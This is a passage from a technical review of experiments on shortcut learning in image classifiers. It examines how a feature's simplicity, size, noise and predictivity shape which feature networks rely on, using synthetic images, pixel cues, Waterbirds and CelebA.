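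If so, the experiment also weakens the link between simplicity bias and adversarial vulnerability, because the networks became much harder to fool while still relying on the digit alone. Using a single simple feature may make a network easier to attack, but it does not make the network vulnerable to changes of this size.

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, adjusted the strength of simplicity bias in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Versions with a weaker bias resisted direct adversarial attacks better, as Shah and colleagues would expect, but versions with a stronger bias did better on images that differed from the training data. Simplicity bias therefore doesn't always make a network less reliable in new conditions, perhaps because the simple features sometimes remain valid there.

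### Other attempted remedies

Shah and colleagues tried other common techniques, mostly on lists of numbers rather than images. Changing the optimiser or the activation function, which is the nonlinear step in each layer, made no difference. Neither did dropout, which switches off random units during training, or a penalty on large weights.

Combining networks also did not improve accuracy when the simple feature was noisy. In one test, a single network was about 75% accurate, and groups of three, five and ten networks did no better. All the networks had learned the same noisy feature and made the same mistakes, so combining their answers could not correct those mistakes.

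Starting a network from weights already trained on the complex features did help somewhat. The network continued to use those features to some extent after the researchers introduced the simple one, so the outcome depends partly on what a network has learned before.

Activation functions may also matter more than the original tests suggested. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) concludes that the bias depends on design choices, particularly the activation function. Shah and colleagues compared only four common activation functions, so less conventional ones could still have an effect.

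### Must a shortcut be easier than the core feature?

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, propose that a non-core feature harms a network only if it is easier for that network to learn than the core feature. They measure difficulty by prediction depth, which is lower for easier images. At each layer, a simple classifier labels an image by finding training images that produce similar activity. The image's prediction depth is the earliest layer after which the label stops changing.

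They tested the proposal with joined images in which both halves predicted the label perfectly, treating the bottom half as the core feature. Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. They trained a ResNet-18, then measured its accuracy on test images with the top half blanked. The numbers in brackets are average prediction depths.

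| Non-core half | Core half | Accuracy from core half alone |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 98.95% |
| MNIST (2.2) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 50.75% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | KMNIST (5) | 98.30% |
| MNIST (2.2) | KMNIST (5) | 50.48% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | MNIST (2.2) | 99.5% |
| KMNIST with a white patch (1.1) | MNIST (2.2) | 68.78% |

When the non-core half was harder than the core half, the network used the core half almost perfectly. When it was easier, accuracy from the core half usually fell to chance. The exception was the white patch. It was the easiest feature of all but reduced accuracy only to about 69% (with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across four runs), so being easier did not guarantee that it would displace the digit.

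A feature's difficulty also depends on the network. Murali and colleagues give the example of a white patch whose position indicates the label. A fully connected network can use the position, so the patch can mislead it. The patch has no effect on a network that processes pieces of the image separately and ignores where they came from.

The same team found signs of the effect in chest X-rays. They trained a network to detect a collapsed lung, using images in which many patients with the condition already had a chest drain, a tube used to treat it. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the network scored 0.94 when the patients with a collapsed lung had drains and 0.74 when they did not. Maps of the network's early layers highlighted the drains. This is weaker evidence than the joined images, because patients with drains may also differ from the others in other ways.

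Both halves of the joined images were perfectly reliable, so those results apply only when features are equally reliable. When reliability differs, a network does not always rely on the easier feature. In Hermann and Lampinen's strings, the network came to rely mainly on the XOR, the harder feature, when the easy feature's predictivity was 0.65. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that even non-core features that are only slightly simpler than the core feature, or about as complex, can greatly slow the learning of the core feature. It also reports that networks continue to represent the non-core feature after learning the core one well.

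### Are simplicity and availability the same thing?

Most of these experiments change simplicity and availability together. Hermann and Lampinen's easy feature needed only a linear rule, and a decoder could read it before training, while their XOR feature needed a more complex rule, and a decoder could not read it at first. Nesting has the same limitation because it makes the rule more complex and the feature harder to extract.

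A feature's simplicity and its prominence do not always go together, however. A faint tint over a whole image is simple, since averaging the pixels would reveal it, but it changes each pixel very little. The outline of a bird that fills the frame is large, but recognising it takes a complex rule.

Hermann and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that simplicity alone does not explain which features networks favour. In their amplification experiments, nonlinear networks favoured the amplified feature over another that was equally simple by Shah and colleagues' measure. The two features should also be about equally simple by description length, the measure Marty and colleagues use.

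Size does not fully explain which feature a network uses. In MNIST-CIFAR, the digit and the photograph each take up half of the image, and the digit's strokes fill only part of its half. Networks still rely on the digit, although its high contrast and plain background may help as much as its simplicity. In another experiment, Murali and colleagues trained a network to recognise ten Japanese characters from images in which the position of a white patch also indicated the character. The network classified only about 8% of the original, patch-free images correctly, compared with about 98% for a network trained without patches. A small feature can therefore dominate if it is bright and its position is predictable.

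One of Shah and colleagues' artificial datasets comes closer to testing simplicity against signal strength. It contained ten simpler features with five bands each and ten more complex ones with seven. All had the same overall range, but the gaps between bands were three times as wide in the complex features, which made their labels easier to separate. Even after adversarial training, the networks used only the simpler features. This shows that networks can choose a simpler feature over one that separates the labels more widely, although widening the gaps is not the same as amplifying the feature.

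How much simplicity and availability differ also depends on how researchers measure simplicity. Chang and colleagues smoothed CLIP's activation functions and compared two measures. The older one, based on how much a model's output varies between two images, barely changed, staying at 0.31 or 0.32 in a model based on ResNet-50. Their own, which divides the model's sensitivity to broad patterns by its sensitivity to fine detail, rose from 1.59 to 2.42. But a measure like this describes which image properties affect the output, so its definition of simplicity includes part of what researchers mean by availability.

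A more direct test would dim the digits in MNIST-CIFAR step by step while leaving the photographs unchanged. The rule for telling a zero from a one would stay just as simple, so the brightness at which the network switched to the photographs would show how faint a simple feature has to be before the network relies on a more complex one.

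## Does the larger or the less noisy feature win?

A feature can be easy to extract because it covers many pixels or because it looks much the same in every image. When two features predict the label equally well, a network tends to rely more on the one that is larger or more consistent. The outcome is harder to predict when one feature is larger and the other is more consistent, as with a handwritten digit and a single pixel that never changes.

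### Ten features in pairs

In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) studied both properties using simple drawings. They drew ten features: three shapes (a square, a triangle and a plus), three textures (banded, blocky and wavy) and four colours (blue, red, green and yellow circles). Each image shows two of these on a black background.

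Ten features make 45 possible pairs, and each pair is a class. The researchers divided the 45 classes into nine datasets of five, so that every feature appears in exactly one class of each dataset. Either feature in an image is therefore enough to identify the image's class, and in the basic experiment all ten features have a predictivity of 1.

They trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset, with 300 images per class, and averaged the results over five training runs. They then tested each network on 100 images of each of the 45 pairs. The network had seen five of those pairs in training, and in the other 40 the two features belonged to different classes.

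Suppose that in one dataset class 1 combines a plus with a banded texture, and class 2 combines a blue circle with a triangle. A test image with a plus and a blue circle has one feature from each class. If the network predicts class 1, it has relied on the plus. If it predicts class 1 for 70 of 100 such images, class 2 for 25, and one of the other three classes for 5, the plus scores 0.70 and the blue circle 0.25 on this pair.

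A feature's overall preference score is the number of times the networks chose its class, divided by the number of test images that contained it. The score is relative because each conflict has at most one winner, so the average over all conflicting pairs cannot exceed 0.5, and a higher score for one feature usually means lower scores for others.

### The effect of size

Wolff and Wolff first varied the number of pixels in each feature. They made one shape, one texture and one colour large, another three features small, and the remaining four medium-sized. The networks' preference for a feature rose roughly linearly with its pixel count. When they swapped the sizes of the large and small groups and trained new networks, the order of preference reversed. Features of similar size had similar scores whether they were colours, shapes or textures.

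This seems to conflict with the ranking that Hermann and Lampinen found, in which colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape easier than texture. But their colours, shapes and textures all belonged to the same object, whereas Wolff and Wolff drew each feature as a separate object. They also drew the colours as circles, so a network could have told a blue circle from a square by its outline. The pairs experiment shows that size can outweigh the type of feature in these drawings, but with only three or four examples of each type, it is weaker evidence that type never matters. Wolff and Wolff also applied the idea to images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, and found that masking the background changed which cue a network followed.

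Every feature in the experiment was perfectly predictive, so the results also don't show whether a network would favour a larger feature over a more predictive one. Hermann and colleagues tested this with their circle-and-square images, treating the circle's colour as the potential shortcut and the square's colour as the core feature. The images were 224 by 224 pixels, with the shapes placed at random without overlapping. The circle's area ranged from 400 to 2,000 pixels, one to five times the square's, so even the largest circle filled only about 4% of the image.

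Enlarging the circle gives an ideal classifier no new information, because each shape is a single solid colour and one pixel is as informative as 2,000. When both colours had a predictivity of 0.9, the shortcut bias of a ResNet-18 grew as the circle grew. The researchers then fixed the circle at four times the square's area and made its colour less predictive than the square's. The network still relied on the circle more than the ideal classifier would have.

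A likely reason larger features win is that a ResNet averages the activity of its last convolutional layer over all positions in the image, so a feature that activates filters at more positions contributes more to the average. This may explain why larger features have an early advantage, but not why the advantage lasts, because training could compensate by giving the smaller feature a larger weight.

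### Object size in photographs

Size also matters in photographs, although it is harder to isolate. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) cut objects out of images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and used another model to fill the holes. They then pasted each object back at three sizes, onto either its own filled-in background or one chosen at random. The results below are for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with the object in the centre.

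| Object's share of the image | Accuracy on its own background | Accuracy on a random background |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 38.6% | 8.7% |
| 9/64 | 56.5% | 28.4% |
| 1/4 | 65.9% | 46.6% |

Changing the background reduced accuracy much more when the object was small. At the largest object size, accuracy on a random background was 71% of accuracy on the object's own background, and at the smallest it was 23%. Changing the object's size also affected accuracy far more than moving it to a corner did.

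However, shrinking an object removes detail as well as area, which is one reason accuracy also falls when the object is on its own background. A network might rely on the background only because it can no longer recognise the object. The circle-and-square images avoid this problem because a small patch of solid colour is, in principle, as easy to identify as a large one.

Fatima and colleagues also compared whole ImageNet classes. Classes with smaller and less centred objects tended to be easier to recognise with the object removed, which suggests the network had learned more from their backgrounds. The correlation was weak, as they expected, because classes also differ in how hard their objects are to recognise.

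### The lone pixel

A network can use a single pixel instead of a whole object, so size alone does not decide which feature it uses. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* by adding one pixel near the left edge of each MNIST training image, at a position that indicated the digit. Both the pixel and the digit therefore identified the label. A digit typically covers more than a hundred of an MNIST image's 784 pixels.

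The networks made no errors on the training images. When the researchers removed the pixel from the test images, a ResNet misclassified 73.8% of the digits, even though the digits had not changed. Networks trained on ordinary MNIST make almost no mistakes, and random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

In the lone-pixel test, the originally reported error rate was 73.8%, which is an accuracy of about 26%. Wolff and Wolff instead describe a fall in accuracy from 100% to 13%. Their figure seems to come from a remark by Jacobsen and colleagues that error rates reached 87%, but that rate belongs to a second test, in which each digit had its own type of background texture during training and a random one at test time. A different network design was right about 43% of the time in the lone-pixel test. The networks therefore relied mainly on the pixel, but did not always ignore the digit completely.

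Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the loss function. Once a network can predict the label from the pixel, also using the digit barely reduces the loss further. This could explain why a network stops after learning one feature, but it applies equally to a network that learns the digit first, so some other property must make the pixel easier to learn.

### Does the pixel win because it never varies?

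Wolff and Wolff propose that the pixel wins because it varies less than the digit. The pixel is always in the same place for a given label, while a handwritten seven may be upright or slanted, thick or thin, with or without a bar. In their terms, the digit has more signal but also more noise.

They had already found this kind of effect in the pairs experiment, where they kept the blue circle the same size but shifted its hue by a random amount in each image, during both training and testing. The networks' preference for the circle fell roughly linearly as the range of hues widened. Hermann and colleagues report a related result for noise added to photographic backgrounds.

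Another kind of noise is overlap between features of different classes. Wolff and Wolff moved the blue circle's colour step by step towards green, again without changing its size. The networks' preference for both the blue and the green circle fell as the overlap increased, with a correlation of about −0.9.

Neither change has to reduce predictivity. An ideal classifier can still identify the blue circle every time if its hues don't overlap with those of the other circles, and it can separate two fixed colours that are very similar. But if the blue circle's hues extend into green, or it becomes fully green, colour no longer identifies the class reliably. Small amounts of variation or overlap therefore mainly affect availability, while large amounts also affect predictivity.

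To test their explanation of the lone pixel, Wolff and Wolff made the digits more uniform. They trained a ResNet-20 on ordinary MNIST and used its internal activity to measure how far each image lay from the average for its digit. They then built training sets from the 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of images closest to the average, plus the full dataset. They added the class-specific pixel to each set, trained new networks, and tested them on digits alone, pixels alone, and both together.

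With the full range of digits, the networks could not classify digits without the pixel. As the digits became more uniform, accuracy on digits alone rose and accuracy on pixels alone fell. At the 5% cut-off, the networks classified ordinary test digits fairly well. Accuracy stayed high throughout when both features were present.

At intermediate levels of variation, the networks did well with both features together but poorly with either one alone. Wolff and Wolff suggest that these networks had learned an entangled combination of the two, in which case neither feature won.

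The results fit the explanation, but keeping only the images closest to the average did more than reduce variation. It also cut the training set from 55,000 images to 2,750 (5%), and a smaller set is easier to memorise. The images kept may also be the easiest for a network to classify. Training on a random 5% of the digits would show how much of the effect comes from the size of the set.

### A pixel that does vary

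Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, found the same failure when the pixel's position and colour varied randomly around an average for each class. They enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs to 224 by 224 pixels and replaced one of the 50,176 pixels in each.

A VGG-16 and a ResNet-101 were almost perfect when the test images contained the expected pixel. Without it, accuracy fell close to the 10% chance level, though the ResNet did somewhat better than the VGG. When the researchers gave each class another class's pixel, accuracy was at or below chance, which is consistent with the networks choosing the class that the pixel indicated.

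The pixel stayed in roughly the same place for each class, so it still varied far less than the aeroplanes and horses in the photographs. This experiment is therefore consistent with Wolff and Wolff's explanation, but it shows that a feature can displace a much larger one without being identical in every image. It also shows that the effect doesn't depend on MNIST's plain black borders, where almost nothing else could interfere with the pixel.

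The networks relied on the added pixel even though they could learn to recognise objects. In one test, Malhotra and colleagues added pixels to only three of the ten classes. The network classified the seven unaltered classes with almost 90% accuracy, but its answers for the other three still depended completely on the pixel. In another test, they trained a network to about 90% accuracy on unaltered photographs, then continued training with the pixels added. The network came to rely on the pixel and could no longer classify the photographs without it.

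### Signal minus noise

Wolff and Wolff summarise their findings in a proposed rule for how strongly a network will prefer a feature:

preference = signal (pixel count) − noise (deviation + overlap + predictivity)

Deviation here means how much a feature varies between examples of the same class. The rule is a useful list of factors, but it can't be used to calculate which feature wins, because the factors have different units and the rule includes no conversion between them. Signal is measured in pixels, deviation might be a range of hues, and predictivity is a proportion. A lone pixel has a signal of 1 and almost no noise. A digit might have a signal of 100, but whether the rule favours it depends on how its variation is converted into pixels, so the rule is consistent with either feature winning.

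The rule also has the wrong sign for predictivity. Read literally, it implies that a more predictive feature has more noise and is less preferred. Wolff and Wolff found the opposite, so the predictivity term must stand for a lack of predictivity.

Correcting the sign would still leave predictivity grouped with properties that affect availability, although the availability hypothesis is meant to separate the two. In the experiment behind this term, the researchers left the blue circle out of some images in its class. The circle never pointed to the wrong class, but the network had to use the other feature whenever the circle was missing. The drop in preference for the circle could therefore come from the labels alone, even if the circle was just as easy to extract as before.

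Malhotra and colleagues found the same effect with the lone pixel. When the pixel appeared in only 90% of the training photographs, accuracy on photographs without it was about 70%, compared with about 90% for a network trained on unmodified photographs. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports a larger change in a four-class test with greyscale textures. Classifiers trained on images whose texture matched the class no more often than chance were right on 81.4% of images in which shape and texture conflicted. Those trained on images whose texture always matched were right on 2.6%.

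Every term in the rule describes the images, but availability also depends on the network. Malhotra and colleagues replaced the first layer of a VGG-16 with fixed filters modelled on cells in the visual cortex, which respond to edges and bars. With filters tuned to sufficiently broad patterns, removing the lone pixel no longer reduced accuracy, even though the pixel was the same size and varied just as much as before. However, accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs fell from about 95% to about 70%.

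### A ratio instead of a subtraction

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, give a more precise account that keeps predictivity separate. They represent each feature as a fixed pattern of input values, v, with random noise added. The feature's noise-to-signal ratio is

R = σ / ‖v‖

where σ is the amount of noise and ‖v‖ is the length, or strength, of the pattern. For a patch of uniform brightness on a black background, ‖v‖² is proportional to the number of pixels, so size has a natural place in the formula.

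Their theorems describe the early training of a two-layer network. At first, the core feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to ‖v‖². The non-core feature's contribution also depends on how often it matches the label. With two equally common labels and a non-core feature that matches with probability ρ, it grows faster than the core feature if

(2ρ − 1) × ‖v_non-core‖² > ‖v_core‖²

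At the same brightness, a background patch that matched the label 95% of the time would need about 11% more pixels than the core feature to grow faster. If it matched 75% of the time, it would need twice as many pixels as the core feature.

Noise starts to matter slightly later. Yang and colleagues show that, if mismatched images are rare, the core feature contributes at most about √2 × R_non-core / R_core on images whose non-core feature matches the label. For a network trained to output +1 or −1, this limit is about 0.14 when the non-core feature's ratio is a tenth of the core feature's. A lone pixel that never varies has a ratio of zero, so the limit on the digit's contribution would be close to zero. This matches the lone-pixel result, although real digits vary in more complicated ways than a fixed pattern with random noise.

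The ratio and the subtraction predict different results when the same noise affects both features. Subtracting an equal amount from each would leave the gap between them unchanged, whereas under the ratio, equal noise does less harm to the stronger feature. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, adding random noise to whole images of coloured digits increased the network's bias towards colour, which accounted for more of the pixel variation than the digits did. This favours the ratio if the noise affected colour and digit equally.

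## What happens when the bird or its background is altered?

Experiments with coloured circles and squares show that size can give a feature more influence, but the background of a photograph also has texture, fine detail and a mixture of colours. Hermann and colleagues first used unaltered photographs and varied how often the background matched the label. They then altered the photographs, for example by blurring the background or enlarging the bird, and trained new networks on them.

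The networks relied on the background more than the ideal classifier would, and they relied on it less when it was smaller, blurrier or noisier. Both findings fit the availability hypothesis. But blurring or covering a background can make it harder for any classifier to tell land from water, so lost information may explain part of the drop in reliance.

### Varying the background's predictivity

For the first test, the researchers generated Waterbirds images in which bird and background were unrelated. They selected training sets of 1,200 images from these, keeping the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varying the background's. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on each set, then tested it on 1,000 congruent and 1,000 incongruent images.

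As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose sharply on congruent images and fell sharply on incongruent ones, while the ideal classifier's accuracy changed far less. A classifier that could identify both features perfectly should classify by the bird whenever the two conflict, provided that the features' errors are independent and the background is less predictive than the bird.

Lim and colleagues fine-tuned a similar network, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, on the standard Waterbirds set. It correctly classified 92.7% of waterbirds over water but only 47.2% of waterbirds over land. It mistook 0.6% of landbirds over land for waterbirds, and 24.0% of landbirds over water.

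Hermann and colleagues conclude from the gap between the network and the ideal classifier that the background is more available than the bird. However, the ideal classifier is given the kinds of bird and background, while the network has to learn to recognise both from 1,200 photographs. A network that identified the kind of bird in only 80% of images would get the label right about 79% of the time from the bird alone. For that network, a background with a predictivity of 0.9 could predict the label more accurately than the bird.

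A network that starts from random weights may learn little about the birds. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on the standard Waterbirds set. Its accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 6.9%. They then retrained only the final layer, which works much like a linear decoder, using equal numbers of images from each group. Accuracy on the worst group rose only to 53.9%, so the network's activity contained little usable information about the birds.

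The background could still be the cause if learning it first stopped the network from learning the birds. Training the same network from scratch on birds against plain grey would show whether it can learn them at all. Birds that are hard to learn from a few thousand pictures have a kind of low availability, but that is a different problem from the network ignoring a bird it could recognise.

### Smiles and attractiveness

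Hermann and colleagues repeated the test with CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled yes or no for various attributes. The core feature was whether the face was labelled "attractive", and the non-core feature was whether the person was smiling. As smiling became more predictive, accuracy on incongruent images again fell faster than the ideal classifier's.

A smile mainly changes the mouth, cheeks and eyes, so it covers less of the picture than the whole face does. If smiling is more available than attractiveness, it is probably not because it takes up more pixels. The result therefore extends the evidence beyond large backgrounds.

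The comparison with the ideal classifier is weaker here than for birds, because "attractive" records somebody's opinion, which no classifier could recover perfectly from a picture. Suppose a network could predict that opinion for 80% of faces and recognise whether someone was smiling in 95%. If smiling had a predictivity of 0.9, the network would get the right label for 86% of faces by using the smile, but for at most 80% by using attractiveness. It would then be sensible to rely on the smile when the two features conflict, even if attractiveness were nominally more predictive.

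Lim and colleagues used an easier core feature, whether the person had blond hair. Their network recognised 82.7% of blonde women as blonde but only 40.4% of blond men. But most blond people in CelebA are women, so the network also had fewer blond men to learn from.

### Six alterations

For the altered pictures, Hermann and colleagues combined eight species of waterbird and eight of landbird with land and water scenes. Each training set had 800 to 1,200 images, with equal numbers of the two labels. They held the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. They trained at least 500 networks for each type of alteration and tested them on 400 incongruent images.

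The first alteration changed the bird's size from 5% to 95% by scaling the square region that contains it. Networks classified images by the bird rather than the background more often when the bird was larger. But enlarging the bird also shows it in more detail, as with the resized ImageNet objects. If the percentages refer to the width of the square, a bird at 5% is about 11 pixels across, which is too small to show its bill or feet. The result shows that relative size matters in photographs, but the cause could be either the shrinking background or the clearer bird.

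To change the background without changing the bird, the researchers divided the picture into a 3 by 3 grid, placed the bird in the central cell and removed between one and eight of the other cells. Networks again relied more on the bird as the background shrank. Removing a few cells may not lose much information, because all the land scenes are forests and one cell full of leaves may be enough to identify land. But an ocean picture can be half sky, so removing its lower cells could take away all the water.

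The third alteration converted the background to greyscale and left the bird in colour. Accuracy on incongruent images was higher with grey backgrounds, which suggests that the networks had been using the scenery's colours. Waves and bamboo stems still look different in grey, so a capable classifier should lose little information. But the bird also becomes the only coloured object in the picture, so part of the effect could come from the bird being easier to find.

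The fourth alteration blurred the background with a low-pass filter, which removes detail finer than a chosen cutoff. The cutoff ranged from 224 cycles per image, which leaves the picture unchanged, down to 2. Networks relied more on the bird when the background had lost its fine detail. Blurring removes the detail of a forest's leaves and stems but keeps its green, whereas greyscale removes only the colour. Since both alterations reduced reliance on the background, the networks were probably using both its colour and its detail. As a side effect, blurring the background leaves only the bird with sharp edges.

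The remaining two alterations added noise. Uniform noise changes each pixel by an independent random amount. Its strength ranged from 0 to 255, the full range of brightness, and the researchers clipped any values outside that range. A classifier could recover some of the lost information by averaging over many pixels. Noise spread evenly over 255 levels has a standard deviation of about 74, but averaging over 10,000 pixels reduces this to about 0.7. The overall colour of a scene would therefore remain fairly clear, apart from some distortion from clipping, while its fine texture would be much harder to recover.

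Perlin noise gives neighbouring pixels similar values, so it looks more like clouds than static. Hermann and colleagues built it from patterns with wavelengths from 2 to 128 pixels to match the mix of broad and fine variation in natural scenes. They also tested uniform noise. Averaging nearby pixels does not remove the broad patterns in Perlin noise, because those pixels share nearly the same error. At equal strength, Perlin noise should therefore hide more of a scene's overall colour and layout than uniform noise does. Networks relied more on the bird as either kind of noise increased.

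### Networks trained from scratch and a frozen one

Hermann and colleagues tried the six alterations with two networks. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights for 30 passes through the data. They also took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer, for 15 passes. The alterations had similar effects on both networks. The researchers report that pretraining helped, and suggest that it had taught the network to ignore some kinds of variation.

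The comparison shows that the effect isn't limited to small networks trained from scratch. But the two networks also differ in depth, in how many layers were trained and in length of training, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from pretraining.

The frozen network does help show whether the bird was recognisable at all. Kirichenko and colleagues compared three versions of ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. The figures are accuracies on the worst of the four groups.

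| ResNet-50 | After ordinary training | After retraining the final layer on balanced groups |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 6.9% | 53.9% |
| ImageNet weights, trained further on Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| ImageNet weights, frozen | – | 88.7% |

The bottom row shows that a linear classifier can identify the birds well from the activations of a frozen ImageNet network. If such a network still relies on the background, it is probably not because it lacks bird features. The frozen ResNet-50 is therefore better evidence than the ResNet-18 that networks use one feature over another when both are usable.

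A single linear layer can show a preference here, even though linear networks had almost no bias in the artificial data. The final layer of a ResNet-50 receives 2,048 numbers for each picture, more than the number of training images, so many different sets of weights can fit the training labels perfectly. Training was also short, at roughly 375 to 570 steps, which favours whatever has the strongest effect on the frozen activity.

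### Can the bird be the shortcut?

If the background is more available than the bird, it should be easier to mislead a network about the bird than about the background. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks to name the background, with the bird as the non-core feature, so their results can be used to check this. All the networks in the table were ResNet-50s with ImageNet weights that the researchers trained further. The figures are again for the worst group.

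| Training images | Naming the bird: ordinary images | Naming the bird: bird on grey | Naming the background: ordinary images | Naming the background: background alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird and background unrelated | 91.9% | 94.7% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| 95% matched | 73.8% | 93.7% | 77.4% | 93.1% |
| All matched | 38.4% | 94.0% | 36.1% | 92.7% |
| Core feature alone | 75.2% | 95.5% | 91.8% | 92.4% |

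When the bird and background matched in 95% of the images, accuracy on the worst group was lower than when the two were unrelated, by 18 percentage points for naming the bird and 16 for naming the background. The bird was therefore almost as harmful a shortcut as the background, so there is little sign that backgrounds are more available than birds in this network.

The row for fully matched images also suggests that the network did not simply prefer backgrounds to birds. The bird and background indicate the same label in every training image, so naming the bird and naming the background are the same task during training. The 38.4% accuracy in naming the bird means that the network usually followed the background in one kind of mismatched picture, and the 36.1% accuracy in naming the background means that it usually followed the bird in one kind. If separate training runs behave alike, these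 must be different kinds of picture.

ImageNet pretraining may explain why. It teaches a network to recognise objects, including many birds, so birds should be more available to that network than to one that starts from random weights. Hermann and colleagues' ResNet-18 was not pretrained on ImageNet.

In the bottom row, networks trained only on birds against grey did much worse when scenery was added behind the bird, whereas networks trained only on scenery did about as well with a bird in front as without one. An unfamiliar background apparently disrupts a network more than an unfamiliar bird does, perhaps because it fills more of the picture. The disruption cannot come from a link between background and label in the Waterbirds training images, because the networks it affected were trained on birds without backgrounds.

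### Where the networks look

Hermann and colleagues checked their results with attribution maps, which estimate how much each part of a picture affects a network's answer. They compared a ResNet-18 trained on birds at 40% size with one trained on birds at 80%. The maps mainly highlighted the background for the network trained on smaller birds, and the bird for the one trained on larger birds. Both networks were given the same test pictures, so the difference cannot come from larger birds taking up more of the maps.

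The maps come from four methods of two kinds. RISE and Sobol indices cover parts of the picture in many combinations and record how the network's score changes. Saliency and SmoothGrad use gradients to find the pixels where a small change would affect the score most. Agreement between such different methods makes it less likely that the pattern is an artefact of one of them. But the maps only confirm which part of the picture each network used, not why. A network would also use the bird if the background had become uninformative.

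Other maps conflict on which feature a network uses first. Lim and colleagues split the output of a small two-layer convolutional network into components that training learns at different speeds, and found that the fastest-learned components responded mainly to the background. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) reports the opposite order for a network trained on Waterbirds. Its maps centred on the bird at the fifth pass and moved to the background later. The availability hypothesis would suggest that easily extracted features come first, so the background should have appeared earlier. The networks and mapping methods differ too much for these maps to settle which feature comes first.

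### Less available, or less informative?

The availability explanation of the six alterations assumes that a blurred or noisy background indicates land or water as reliably as before and is only harder to use. The predictivity that Hermann and colleagues report depends on how often a land scene accompanies a landbird, so damaging the scene does not change it. But a network relies on how often the scene it can make out agrees with the label, and damage can lower this effective predictivity.

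Kirichenko and colleagues provide a starting point. Their network that learned from backgrounds alone identified 95.2% of unaltered test backgrounds correctly. A background with a nominal predictivity of 0.95 would therefore have an effective predictivity of about 0.91:

0.95 × 0.952 + 0.05 × 0.048 ≈ 0.91

If blurring lowered the network's accuracy on backgrounds to 80%, the effective predictivity would be only 0.77. Even the best possible classifier should then give the background less weight.

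The same researchers found that a network's score for a label on a Waterbirds image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If anything weakens the background's contribution, the bird will therefore determine the label in more of the images where the two conflict. This happens whether the background has lost information or has just become harder to extract, so it is hard to tell from the network's answers alone which explanation is correct.

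Hermann and colleagues do not report testing how well a network can identify the altered backgrounds when they are shown alone. Without that test, the six alterations show that a background's properties affect how much networks rely on it, but not that availability is the cause in each case. Lost information is the most serious concern for heavy noise, strong blurring and the removal of most of the grid, and less of a concern for greyscale and the removal of a few cells.

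A background-only test can also measure how far a trained model relies on the bird and the background, rather than how much the background reveals about land and water. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) tested a trained Waterbirds model on 1,000 test images with either the background or the bird covered, without retraining. Average accuracy was 84.7% on the full images, 84.1% with the background covered and 61.3% with the bird covered. The correct answer was still the kind of bird, so even a model that identified every background perfectly would score about 50% with the bird covered. The 61.3% figure therefore does not mean that the backgrounds contained little information.

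### A control that would separate them

The missing control would start by training a ResNet-18 to tell land from water using only the altered backgrounds. Its accuracy would show how much of the information that network can use. Murali and colleagues describe a measure of this kind, called usable information. For a single picture, it is

log₂(probability of the right label, given the picture) − log₂(probability of the right label, given no picture)

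The first probability comes from a model trained on the pictures, and the second from one trained without them. If land and water are equally common, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 has gained about 0.93 bits from the picture, and one that gives it 0.8 has gained about 0.68 bits. Encrypting the picture without losing any information would leave ordinary mutual information unchanged but reduce usable information, because the model could no longer use the picture.

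This also means that a fall in usable information could have either cause. A second, much stronger classifier would help tell them apart, ideally a large pretrained one with many more background images to learn from. If it still identified 95% of the blurred backgrounds while the ResNet-18 identified far fewer, the blur would have kept the information but made it less available to the ResNet-18. If both did badly, the blur had probably destroyed the information.

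Researchers could then compare altered and unaltered backgrounds at the same effective predictivity. In the example above, they would compare blurred backgrounds with a nominal predictivity of 0.95 and an effective one of 0.77 to unaltered backgrounds with a nominal predictivity of about 0.8. If networks relied on both equally, lost information could fully explain the effect of blurring. If they relied less on the blurred ones, something else, such as availability, would also have to contribute. Hermann and colleagues already varied the background's predictivity alongside each alteration, so they would mainly need to add the background-only classifiers.

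They would also need a condition in which the background has a predictivity of 0.5, so it does not help predict the label. *Complexity Matters* uses this baseline in artificial tasks to measure how quickly a network learns the core feature when no other feature competes with it. With photographs, it would show whether covering or blurring the scenery makes the bird easier to recognise just by removing clutter. The baseline should include both altered and ordinary test images, because Hermann and colleagues do not specify whether their test images had the same alterations as the training images, and Kirichenko and colleagues' results suggest that unfamiliar scenery alone can cause mistakes.

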